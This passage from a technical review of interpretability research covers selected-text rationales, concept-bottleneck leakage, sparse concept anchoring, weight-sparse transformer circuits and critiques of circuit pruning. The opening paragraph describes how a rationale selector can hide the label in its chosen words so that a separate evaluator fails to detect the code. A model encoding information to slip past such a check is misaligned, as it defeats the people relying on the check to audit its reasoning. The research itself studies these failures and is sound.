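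Automatic checks can miss this kind of code. The EVAL-X test shows the selected words to a separate evaluator that never learned the selector's code. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tried to evade the test on film reviews by first choosing a label and then picking words statistically associated with it. For selections of 10 to 100 tokens, the evaluator's accuracy stayed within the 10 per cent drop that the test allows. The evaluator recognizes "disappointed" as negative as well as the predictor does, so its accuracy does not reveal the code.

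Researchers have proposed several repairs. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a second predictor that sees only the unselected words. The selector receives the penalty

max(L_sel − L_rest + h, 0)

where L_sel is the loss of the predictor that reads the selection, L_rest is the loss of the one that reads the remainder, and h is a margin. If the selector picks "Lovely", the remainder still contains "smells of wet cardboard", so both losses can be near zero and the penalty is h. If it picks the whole phrase, the second predictor has to guess. Its loss is then about 0.69, and the penalty is zero for any margin up to that value.

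The paper proves that a selection is a global optimum of the combined objective if it suffices for the prediction, leaves too little information for that prediction in the rest of the text, and is short and continuous. Training may not reach that optimum. Even if it does, the proof concerns what the selection contains and does not establish that the predictor uses the words a reader would. A predictor that receives "smells of wet cardboard" could still respond to the phrase's position.

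*FR* (2022) makes the selector and the predictor share one encoder, which makes it harder for the predictor to learn its own interpretation of uninformative fragments. Liu and colleagues rate it as the strongest of the earlier fixes but note that such methods can still fail. Their own method trains an attacker to pick words from a review that make the predictor give the wrong label. Training then pushes the predictor's output on those words towards 50 per cent.

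Suppose the selector picks full stops in 80 per cent of positive reviews and 10 per cent of negative ones. If there are equally many reviews of each kind, a review with a selected full stop is positive with probability 0.8/0.9 = 0.89. Nearly every negative review also contains a full stop, which the attacker can use to make the predictor answer wrongly, so the predictor learns to ignore full stops. The attacker would find "delicious" much less often in negative reviews, so the predictor should keep associating it with positive ones. For the same reason, the method may not remove a code that uses words like "disappointed". Liu and colleagues report better results than recent rival methods on six text and two graph datasets.

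### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

In a selected-text model, the predictor can treat a word as a code because nothing fixes what the selection means. A concept bottleneck model tries to fix the meanings with labels. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes it as two functions in sequence:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The encoder g turns the input into concept scores ĉ, and the head f predicts the label from the scores alone. In the version that trains both parts together, the loss penalizes wrong label predictions and scores that differ from the concept labels.

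Suppose there are four equally common bird species and a single concept, "curved beak". Species A and B have curved beaks, and C and D do not.

| Species | True concept | Soft score | Hard value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.97 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

The true concept and the hard value each give 1 bit of information about the species, which separates A and B from C and D. The soft score gives 2 bits, enough to identify the species exactly, but the extra bit is unrelated to beaks.

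The concept loss does almost nothing to prevent this. With cross-entropy and natural logarithms, the average loss for these scores is 0.0624. If the network gave 0.94 to every curved beak and 0.06 to every other beak, the loss would be 0.0619. The scores that allow perfect species predictions therefore increase the concept loss by only 0.0005, and concept accuracy is 100 per cent in both cases.

An intervention would expose the leak. If a person confirmed that a bird of species B has a curved beak and raised the curved-beak score from 0.91 to 1, the edit would be correct, but the head would wrongly change its prediction from B to A because it has learned that scores above 0.94 mean species A.

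*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model predicts whether a person is male. The model encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because the team helps to predict the answer, but a reader would not suspect this from the score's name.

Hard concepts pass on only the rounded values. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc information bottleneck. Hard values can still leak information through the species codes that Saralajew and colleagues described.

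### Measuring leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage for concept i as

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Y is the label, Ĉᵢ is the predicted concept and Cᵢ is the true concept. In the bird example, the left side is 2 bits and the right side is 1 bit.

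*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two leakage measures for four architectures, each trained once. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the label, averaged over concepts. Inter-concept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other, averaged over pairs.

| Architecture | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
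|---|---|---|
| CBM (the basic model) | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| CEM (a vector for each concept) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| ProbCBM (a probability distribution for each concept) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| ECBM (an energy-based model) | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

CEM leaks about twice as much as the basic model on both measures, which is consistent with the claim in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that concept vectors tend to amplify leakage. ProbCBM leaks about twice as much as the basic model on the first measure and more than three times as much on the second. Each model was run only once, so smaller differences, such as the one between CEM and ProbCBM on the first measure, could be due to chance.

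ECBM appears almost free of leakage, but *Measuring What Matters* attributes this to ECBM predicting the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept scores don't have to carry extra information, because the decision doesn't go through them. A leakage score is therefore useful only together with a test of whether the label depends on the concepts.

Averages over single concepts and pairs can also miss a code. Suppose the four species have two true concepts, both present only in A and B. The first concept is predicted correctly, but the second is predicted to be present in A and C. Each predicted concept still carries 1 bit about the species, as the true one does, so concept-task leakage is zero. The two predictions no longer carry information about each other, so inter-concept leakage does not reveal the code either. But together they identify the species, which the true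 concepts cannot do. In this extreme case, the second concept's accuracy of 50 per cent would reveal the problem.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* measures the whole bottleneck instead. It trains one linear classifier on the first ℓ true concepts and another on the first ℓ predicted ones. The score is the second classifier's advantage over the first, averaged over all values of ℓ, with negative values counted as zero and the result normalized. It can detect codes spread over several concepts. But mistakes in the predicted concepts lower the second classifier's performance while leakage raises it, so the score can be low even when both are present.

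All these measures require estimating how well one quantity predicts another, and the result depends on the estimation method. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested an information-based measure mostly on synthetic data, where they could control the amount of leakage. The measure followed the expected trends, but its stability depended on which classifier they used for the estimate. They left real datasets to future work.

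Removing leakage can make predictions worse if the named concepts do not determine the label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* points out that restricting the head to the concepts can substantially reduce accuracy in models with a bypass around them.

Limiting the number of concepts per decision makes this problem worse. The 2026 comparison varies the architecture, not this limit, but arithmetic gives some bounds. Suppose a model must distinguish 200 equally common species using the same five concepts. Five hard values have 32 combinations, so the model can predict at most 32 species and be right at most 16 per cent of the time. If each soft score has only three distinguishable levels, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, enough for every species. Limiting the number of soft concepts therefore leaves ample room for leakage and increases the training incentive for it.

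The bound of 16 per cent does not apply if each species can draw its own five concepts from a longer list. Limiting each species to five concepts shortens the trace, but the scores on the list can still leak, so they need not mean what their names suggest.

### Anchoring a concept to a direction

Concept bottleneck models need a label for every concept in their list. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) instead assigns one chosen concept a place in the network and lets training arrange the rest. "Sparse" refers to the labels, not the weights or activations.

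Their network is an autoencoder that compresses a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into a state of four or five numbers and then reconstructs it. The network scales every state to length 1, so only its direction matters. Besides the reconstruction error, the loss has a term that keeps the states in a batch from clustering and an anchor term for labelled examples:

1 − z·v

Here z is the state and v is the direction reserved for the concept, which is (1, 0, 0, 0) for red. The term is 0 when z points along v and 1 when z is perpendicular to v.

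Each network saw about 83 examples labelled red among 96,064 training samples, or 0.09 per cent. The samples are repeated draws from a grid of only 512 colours, which makes this low figure less remarkable. Pure red would come up about 188 times, and the paper's labelling rule marks it as red 8 per cent of the time, so it would receive about 15 red labels.

Fraser and Wielopolski tested the anchored direction with suppression and deletion. Suppression subtracts the part of the state that points along v while the network runs. Pure red becomes a vector of zeros, so the decoder's output depends only on its biases. If it then outputs a middle grey, the mean squared error for red is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.25. Deletion permanently zeroes the weights that write to and read from the red dimension. The network then rescales what remains to length 1, which sends red in an unpredictable direction.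 The expected mean squared error between red and a random colour is 1/3.

The table gives the increase in error for the best network of each design.

| Colour | Anchor only: suppression | Anchor only: deletion | With repulsion: suppression | With repulsion: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

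With the anchor alone, deleting red also destroyed cyan. The anchor pulls red to one end of the dimension but leaves the network free to use the other end for the opposite colour. Suppression spared cyan because the appendix defines suppression to act only on states that point towards red. The formula in the main text lacks this restriction and would have removed cyan too. The selectivity of suppression therefore depends on both the rule and how training arranged the colours.

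The second design adds repulsion terms that push all colours away from the red dimension and from the direction opposite to red. These terms are strong early in training, and the anchor later pulls red into the cleared space. With this design, deletion left cyan intact. In both designs, the error after deletion still grows with a colour's similarity to red. This may be desirable for orange, but it means that whoever chooses the concept does not choose exactly where its boundary lies.

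These figures are favourable because Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks per experiment and chose the most selective of those with the best trade-offs. They measured selectivity by R², the share of the variation in error that similarity to red explains. Across all 60 networks in each experiment, R² averaged 0.95 for suppression (standard deviation 0.02) and 0.86 for deletion in the second design (standard deviation 0.15), so whether deletion works cleanly depends a good deal on the random starting weights. They also had to vary the strength of each loss term during training, and found no fixed strengths that worked well.

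The method extends to concepts that need more than one direction. In another experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski confined vivid colours to two dimensions and then deleted both. The errors for red, lime, cyan and purple rose by 0.16 to 0.33, while black, grey and white were unaffected.

Deletion is a more demanding test than a correlation with labels, because it shows that the network could not reconstruct red without the reserved dimension. But the result depends heavily on the small bottleneck, where all information about a colour passes through four or five numbers. A transformer could carry the same concept in other layers or at other positions, and Fraser and Wielopolski have not yet tried the method on language models. They also warn that colours that relied on the deleted dimension could have unusually short states before rescaling, which might help someone find out what the network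 had lost.

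## Transformers trained with few nonzero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all of the weights to be zero. They removed most of the connections in this way to limit the routes that information can take through a transformer.

### Keeping only the largest weights

After every training update, Gao and colleagues keep the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, without adding a penalty to the loss. For example, keeping half of the weights (0.9, −0.7, 0.2, 0.1) would give (0.9, −0.7, 0, 0). The fraction kept is the same for every matrix. It starts at 100 per cent and falls steadily over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A similar rule keeps the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

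The gradual start matters because a deleted weight restarts from zero and can return only if the next update alone makes it larger than the smallest surviving weight. The method leaves many neurons permanently inactive, and Gao and colleagues suspect that it does not search the possible patterns of zeros very efficiently. They also tried the random gates proposed in the 2017 work on L0 regularization, but these gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity.

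Making a model sparser at a fixed width shrank its circuits but worsened its text predictions. Widening a model without adding nonzero weights shrank its circuits and improved its predictions. For example, spreading a million nonzero weights over 50,000 neurons instead of 10,000 would reduce the connections per neuron from 100 to 20.

One component stays dense, a table of how likely each token is to follow the current one, so that the sparse weights don't have to encode common pairs. The table also affects the output without going through the sparse circuit. This is harmless when comparing two prompts that end in the same token, because the table then makes the same contribution to both.

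### Tasks, masks and averages

To test whether the models were easier to interpret, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must end a list with one bracket, or two if the list is nested. In a third, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, so that it can follow the variable's name with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string.

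For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. The candidates for deletion, which they call nodes, are very small: a neuron, one number in an attention head's query, key or value, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to a channel. (A channel is one coordinate of the running state to which each layer adds its output.) Every node gets a mask, a switch that is either on or off. The weights of the model stay fixed, and training adjusts the switches to minimize

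task loss + c × (number of nodes left on)

where c sets the price of a node. A switch has a zero gradient almost everywhere, so they substitute a smooth approximation in the backward pass, much as the straight-through estimator does for rounding. The same switches apply to every prompt and every position, so the result is one circuit for the whole task and not a separate circuit for each example.

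To switch a node off, Gao and colleagues mean-ablate it, replacing its activation with its average over the pretraining data. They prefer this to swapping in activations from the paired prompt, because swapping can miss parts of a circuit. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapped activations would still contain the name. The search could then drop the part of the circuit that copies the name without losing accuracy. An average over unrelated code does not contain the name, so the search has to keep that part.

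The search stops at a task loss of 0.15. If the loss were the same on every example, the model would give the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. Gao and colleagues then count the edges between the remaining nodes. The sparse model needed circuits with about 16 times fewer edges than a dense model that predicts Python equally well. When they ablated only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

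Sparse weights leave each part with fewer connections, so a 16-fold reduction in edges does not mean that 16 times fewer neurons contribute to a decision.

### Closing a string

Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose tasks whose circuits looked simple, so the three circuits are examples of what the method can achieve and not a random sample.

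The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron responds positively to any opening quotation mark, and another responds positively to a double mark and negatively to a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, which determines where it attends, and the second's as its value, which determines what it copies. The head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

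Suppose, using invented numbers, that the query is 1 and the key is 5 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at nine other tokens. Softmax gives the opening mark a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 9) = 0.94. If the value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs 0.94 or −0.94, and the sign determines which mark the model predicts.

This kind of trace is much more informative than a chain such as 227 → 227, because each step has a stated function and the connections between steps are visible. But it does not cover everything these parts do. The two neurons and the head's key and value have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The others could matter for different text. Gao and colleagues checked the circuit's nodes on ordinary code and found that some had the same meaning everywhere and others did not. One output of the head was positive inside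 double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, but they say they cherry-picked this node.

### Predicting a failure

The circuit for nested lists counts brackets by taking an average. Some channels respond to an opening bracket. An attention head whose query is nearly zero attends to all tokens about equally, so it averages this response over the whole context. A second head compares the average with a threshold. The model closes two brackets if the average is above the threshold and one otherwise.

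Averaging is an odd way to count because the result depends on the length of the text. The table shows invented cases where each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15.

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] | ] |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] | ]] |
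| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ] | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | ]] | ] |

The circuit should therefore fail on long nested lists, and on flat lists that follow an unmatched bracket. Gao and colleagues tested both kinds of input, and the model failed on both. The failure on long lists occurred in the unpruned model and varied with the strength of the channel that holds the average.

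This is better evidence than the diagram itself. The pruning procedure searches for a small set of nodes that does well on the task, so finding one is partly a product of the search. But the search did not select for correct predictions about lists of unusual length. The prediction could also have been wrong, since a model that really counted brackets would have closed a long list correctly. And because the test used the complete model, switching off other nodes cannot have caused the mistake.

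The prediction is stronger evidence for the averaging step than for the rest of the diagram, because any circuit that averages over the context would fail in the same way, whichever neurons it used. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they average too but does not show that they have the same circuit.

Even here the diagram is simplified. Gao and colleagues left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that seemed redundant, and rescaled two of the remaining nodes to compensate. They warn that merging nodes this way can hide superposition, though they think it was harmless in this case. The six channels they describe have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without starting from examples of the task.

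Their third circuit tracks the type of a variable called "current". One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns it a set or a string. When the name appears again, a second head uses the name to find that place and copies the type forward. They say they believe this account from inspecting the circuit, but they don't report testing it by using it to predict a failure.

### Cost, scale and bridges

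Training and running these models takes 100 to 1,000 times more computation than training and running dense models of the same ability. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and weights with scattered zeros don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply blocks can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even special hardware could not close the gap, because it would need extra wiring to send individual weights to the right place. They do not expect to train a frontier model this way. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes the need for separate pretraining as a downside that one accepts to get clean circuits.

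Gao and colleagues also had difficulty scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less so than in dense models. Some nodes also carried information in how strongly they activated. One node in the bracket circuit has three meaningful activation levels, for positions outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list, so a label that explains only when the node is active would be incomplete.

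They hope to learn about dense models through "bridges", pairs of learned maps between the activations of a dense model and a sparse model at the same depth. They train the sparse model and its bridges together so that computation can switch from either model to the other partway through and still produce the dense model's predictions. A change to one readable channel in the sparse model then corresponds to a change in the dense model.

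Gao and colleagues tried this with two four-layer models. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a channel for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that the bridge finds directions that influence the dense model in the expected way, but not that the dense model computes the type of quotation mark by the same steps as the sparse one. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

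They also accept that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness. A stricter method, causal scrubbing, requires that nodes outside the circuit can take any value they have on ordinary data, not just their average, without harming performance, and that values with the same supposed meaning are interchangeable. Their circuits do not fully meet this standard, and in early experiments even the requirement for nodes outside the circuit was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

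### Drori's replication

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work using short children's-style stories, then examined whether the circuits matched the models they came from. All four models had two layers. One was dense, and the other three had between one in 500 and one in 64 nonzero weights.

Drori mostly confirmed the main result, counting nodes instead of edges. In two of three tasks, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. One was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she", and the other was to continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". In the third task, ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less marked. The circuits also looked readable, but Drori found problems when comparing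 them with the unpruned models.

**Pruning can produce a circuit for a nonsense task.** Drori changed the first task so that the right continuation was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the nonsensical word a probability above 95 per cent, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar score on the real task. Since the model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, pruning must have created the behaviour by selecting which nodes to switch off. The huge number of possible selections makes this easier. A model with 10,000 nodes, for example, would have more than 10⁸⁷ possible sets of 30 nodes to keep.

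Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense circuit was three times larger. As a control, any pruning study could usefully report how large a circuit the same search needs for a rule the model does not follow. Without this figure, a reader cannot tell whether 30 nodes is impressive.

In the full model, the attention head that matters for choosing between "he" and "she" attends strongly from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes for this head, so the head attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because the value nodes it keeps respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an average over the sentence contains little except the name. A reader of the circuit would therefore conclude that the model finds the name by averaging over the sentence, when the full model finds it by attending strongly to the name.

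Pruning can change what a node responds to. One node responds positively to male names in the full model but negatively to female names in the pruned circuit. Another detects questions only after pruning. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence does not predict whether the sentence is a question, so it cannot be what makes the model choose a question mark. Labels for these nodes would therefore describe only the pruned network.

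Pruned circuits can behave differently from the full model on new sentences. In the "him" or "her" task, the examples used for pruning always contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. For "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model was right 89 per cent of the time when the genders differed and 81 per cent of the time when they were the same, so it cannot have relied on the second rule. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starts and kept the 77 circuits that performed well enough on the original examples. Many of these were almost always wrong when the genders were the same, so pruning had found the rule that the full model did not use.

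Unlike the bracket circuit, which predicted a mistake that the full model went on to make, many of the circuits in this last test predict mistakes that the full model does not make. They do so even though they are small and accurate on the examples that produced them. Pruning runs that differed only in their random starts led to circuits with opposite behaviour, so a single run is weak evidence about a mechanism even when its diagram is easy to read.

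### Is pruning or sparse training at fault?

Drori concludes that the tests show the pruning algorithm is flawed, but have little bearing on whether sparse training is a good idea. The nodes with shifting meanings and the missing attention pattern both arise when one removes the rest of the network. A sparse model could have perfectly readable connections and still yield a misleading circuit if the search for that circuit rewards only low loss and small size.

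Part of the problem may come from Drori's choice of ablation. Most of the experiments set deleted nodes to zero because this usually gave much smaller circuits than setting them to their averages (mean ablation). In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation may have been more faithful, but the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have needed about 100 nodes. The results therefore do not apply directly to the Python circuits, which came from larger models and mean ablation. A commenter on the post was surprised, because their group had generally found that zero ablation gave larger circuits. The commenter also praised the evidence that nodes and attention patterns change after pruning.

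The sensitivity to ablation is an older problem. *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* re-examined well-known circuits in ordinary language models with a more precise method and found two of them much less faithful than reported. The post argues that the type of ablation determines the task the circuit has to perform and therefore which circuit is best, so there is no single correct circuit until the ablation type is fixed.

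Gao and colleagues had anticipated the worry that ablation puts a network into unusual states. They argued that these states should hurt performance much more often than help it, so the method would be more likely to overestimate a circuit's size than to underestimate it. This is plausible for nodes deleted at random, but mask training searches for the rare deletions that help, and the nonsense circuit shows that such a search can succeed. Their learned masks produced much smaller circuits than ranking nodes with gradients did, and some of that advantage could come from finding these helpful deletions.

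Layer normalization is one way the search can exploit this freedom. It divides the network's state by a measure of its overall size, so removing most of the state amplifies whatever is left. Suppose the state is (0.3, 4) and only the first number contributes to the right answer. Dividing by the root mean square, which is 2.84, turns the 0.3 into 0.11. If pruning sets the second number to zero, the root mean square falls to 0.21 and the 0.3 becomes 1.41, more than 13 times its earlier value. This amplification can let a few nodes produce an effect that would otherwise take many.

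Drori tested this by making the pruned network divide by the values from the full network. The circuits became much larger. In one model they behaved more like the full network on the sentences with two names of the same gender, but in a smaller model they behaved less like it, which surprised Drori. The difference may be due to luck in the search settings, since Drori tuned them once for each model and used them for all 100 runs.

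Another commenter, who had seen similar failures when pruning other kinds of graphs, proposed a different repair, in which an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to switch back on. Suppose one node adds 2 to the score of the right answer and another subtracts 2. They cancel out in the full model, but a circuit that keeps only the first node looks confident and correct. The adversary would restore the second node, the circuit's loss would rise, and the search would have to find a different circuit. The adversary must make the same choice for a whole batch of examples, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual examples.

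The criticism affects some claims about the Python models more than others. The unpruned model's behaviour supports the bracket circuit, so the averaging step is fairly secure. The 16-fold difference has less support because it is an average over 20 tasks, and most of those circuits have passed only the ablation tests. As a next step, Drori suggests repairing the pruning method and checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

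### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined individual weights, without extracting a circuit, to see whether sparse training gives each one a single meaning. They tried to describe when each weight matters across all the text that a model normally reads.

They set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sees the most affected passages and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each of which is a guess at what the passages have in common. One function might return true when the current token is "import" or "from". To score a function, they remove the weight everywhere except where the function is true. Let L₀ be the intact model's loss, L_off its loss without the weight, and L_f its loss when the weight is active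 only where the function f is true. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀)/(L_off − L₀)

They compute the same quantity with the weight active only where f is false, and call it the inverse. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. For example, suppose the loss is 2.3400 with the weight and 2.3404 without it. If the loss is 2.3401 with the weight active only where f is true, and 2.3403 with it active only where f is false, then recovery is 0.75, the inverse is 0.25 and the score is 0.75, which is just enough to count as interpretable. The function must also be true for at most half of all positions. A random function that is true half the time would recover about half of the effect and score about 0.5, so it would fail.

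Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied the test to one of the sparse Python models, to a sparse and a dense model from Drori's work, and to Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. To pass in the last column, a weight had to score reliably well over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
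|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Published figures for this study differ. Its conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, which match the column for one new sample. The abstract of the full paper gives 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which matches none of the columns. The strictest test is the most informative because it removes descriptions that happened to fit one sample. It lowers the figures for all four models but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models.

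Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also varied the threshold, the number of guesses and the language model that wrote them. The ranking of the models stayed the same, although the choice of language model changed the percentages by up to 30 points. Descriptions worked best for weights with a large effect. In the sparse models, about a quarter of those weights passed the strictest test. The dense models had hardly any weights with an effect that large, presumably because their computation is spread across many small weights.

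The dense story model is the closest control, but it may differ in more than sparsity. The only dense model that Drori lists has a state of 128 numbers, while the sparse ones have at least 1,024. If these are the models in the comparison, the sparse models' advantage could come partly from their greater width, which gives them more room to keep concepts apart. That would fit the finding that wider sparse models have smaller circuits.

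The passing descriptions are also quite modest. Most check whether the current token is on a short list, and a few look at its neighbours. They specify when a weight matters but not what it does. A weight that matters after every digit could raise one prediction after some digits and lower it after others. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge this, but argue that their percentages are still a lower bound because short Python functions cannot express ideas such as whether a phrase refers to a person. For example, the best description of one weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the function could see only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also see the eight tokens before it.

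They also count weights that are exactly zero as trivially interpretable, and so conclude that the great majority of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation. This is true in a sense, but a reader who wants to check a decision cares about the weights that contribute to it. At least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in both sparse models failed the strictest test.

A neuron's label can leave out details of what the neuron does. One neuron in the Python model seems to detect numbers, but its nine input weights respond to different cases, such as numbers with one, two or three digits. A neuron in the story model responds to verbs such as "whispered" and "announced". Among the 20 strongest of its 86 input weights, some raise its activation for those verbs, while others lower it for verbs such as "thought", for words such as "would", or near commas and full stops. These effects fit together,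 so the neuron's label is incomplete but not wrong.

### Pruning an ordinary vision model

Sparse training would matter less if deleting weights from a finished model gave the same benefit. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tried this with DeiT-III, a transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The main pruning method, Wanda, multiplies each weight's size by the strength of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products. Zhang removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights, then trained the model further to recover some of its accuracy. As a control, Zhang gave an unpruned copy of the model the same further training.

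Zhang extracted circuits for 100 classes, with precautions that answer much of Drori's criticism. Each circuit had to reproduce its model's decisions, including the mistakes, so the search was not rewarded for finding a better rule than the model's. Zhang also prevented normalization from amplifying the remaining nodes more than it does in the full model. Before comparing circuits from different models, Zhang trimmed them until each agreed with its own model to the same degree.

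The table compares the dense model with pruned models that were further trained on the correct labels. Modularity measures how cleanly the weights split into groups, compared with shuffled weights. Neuron selectivity measures how well the neurons most important for a class separate it from other classes, from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation).

| Model | Modularity | Circuit size (% of nodes) | Share of surviving weights in circuit (%) | Neuron selectivity |
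|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.27 | 15.0 | 22.8 | 0.853 |
| Dense, trained further | 0.27 | – | – | 0.773 |
| 70% pruned | 0.54 | 15.8 | 24.2 | 0.791 |
| 90% pruned | 1.03 | 15.8 | 24.9 | 0.774 |

The pruned models' circuits contained about a third as many weights as the dense model's when 70 per cent of all weights were deleted, and about a ninth as many when 90 per cent were, which is roughly what deleting weights everywhere would produce. The circuits had slightly more nodes than the dense model's. In a separate comparison, the control's circuits were 0.24 percentage points larger than the dense model's. The circuits of different classes also overlapped at least as much as before. A person checking one of these decisions would have fewer connections to follow, but just as many parts to understand.

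Neurons did not become more selective than in the original model either. The control showed that further training alone lowered their selectivity, and pruning at 70 per cent recovered only a little of the loss. Attribution maps, which are meant to mark the pixels that drove a prediction, got worse when compared with random deletion. Deleting the marked pixels lowered the pruned models' confidence more, which usually indicates a good map, but so did deleting pixels at random. The maps' advantage over random deletion fell from 0.18 in the dense model to 0.14 and then to 0.01.

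Zhang also gives good evidence that the extracted circuits matter. Zhang deleted 70 per cent of the weights without further training, then restored the deleted weights that lay inside the dense model's circuit for a class. This undid 93 per cent of the damage, measured by the probability the model gave the classes. Restoring the same number of weights in other circuits or in random sets of nodes undid at most 42 per cent. Accuracy on American alligators, for example, fell from 92 to 48 per cent after the deletion and returned to 92 after the circuit's weights were restored. The test restores weights to a damaged network instead of removing parts from a working one, so it checks the circuits without relying on mean ablation.

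### Why the results differ

Zhang suggests that timing explains the difference between the vision models and the Python models. A network that is sparse for much of its training can organize its computation around the few connections it has. Pruning a trained network removes connections from a computation that developed without that limit, and further training may repair the computation without reorganizing it. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test this, but Zhang has not done so.

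Several other differences could produce the same result. The Python models keep as few as one weight in 1,000, while the vision models keep at least one in ten, so the vision models may be too dense for the benefit to appear. The Python models were also made wider as they became sparser, whereas pruning leaves the number of neurons unchanged. Zhang cites a method that rewrites a trained language model's weights as sparse factors and finds smaller circuits at equal fidelity. Like pruning, this method starts from a trained dense model, but it also creates new units, which suggests that having extra units matters as well as when sparsity is imposed.

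The studies also count different things. The 16-fold figure refers to edges. The pruned vision models also look simpler by edge count, but their decisions involve as many nodes as before. Drori's sparse models had fewer nodes in most comparisons, which suggests that sparse training reduces more than the number of edges, but Drori later criticized the pruning method that produced those circuits. Zhang found that when normalization could amplify the remaining nodes, circuits from the dense model lost much more of their agreement with the full model than circuits from the 90 per cent pruned models. A comparison that ignores this effect can make sparse models look simpler than they are. Gao and colleagues do not mention limiting normalization when pruning, so part of the advantage they found for sparse models could have the same cause.

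### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

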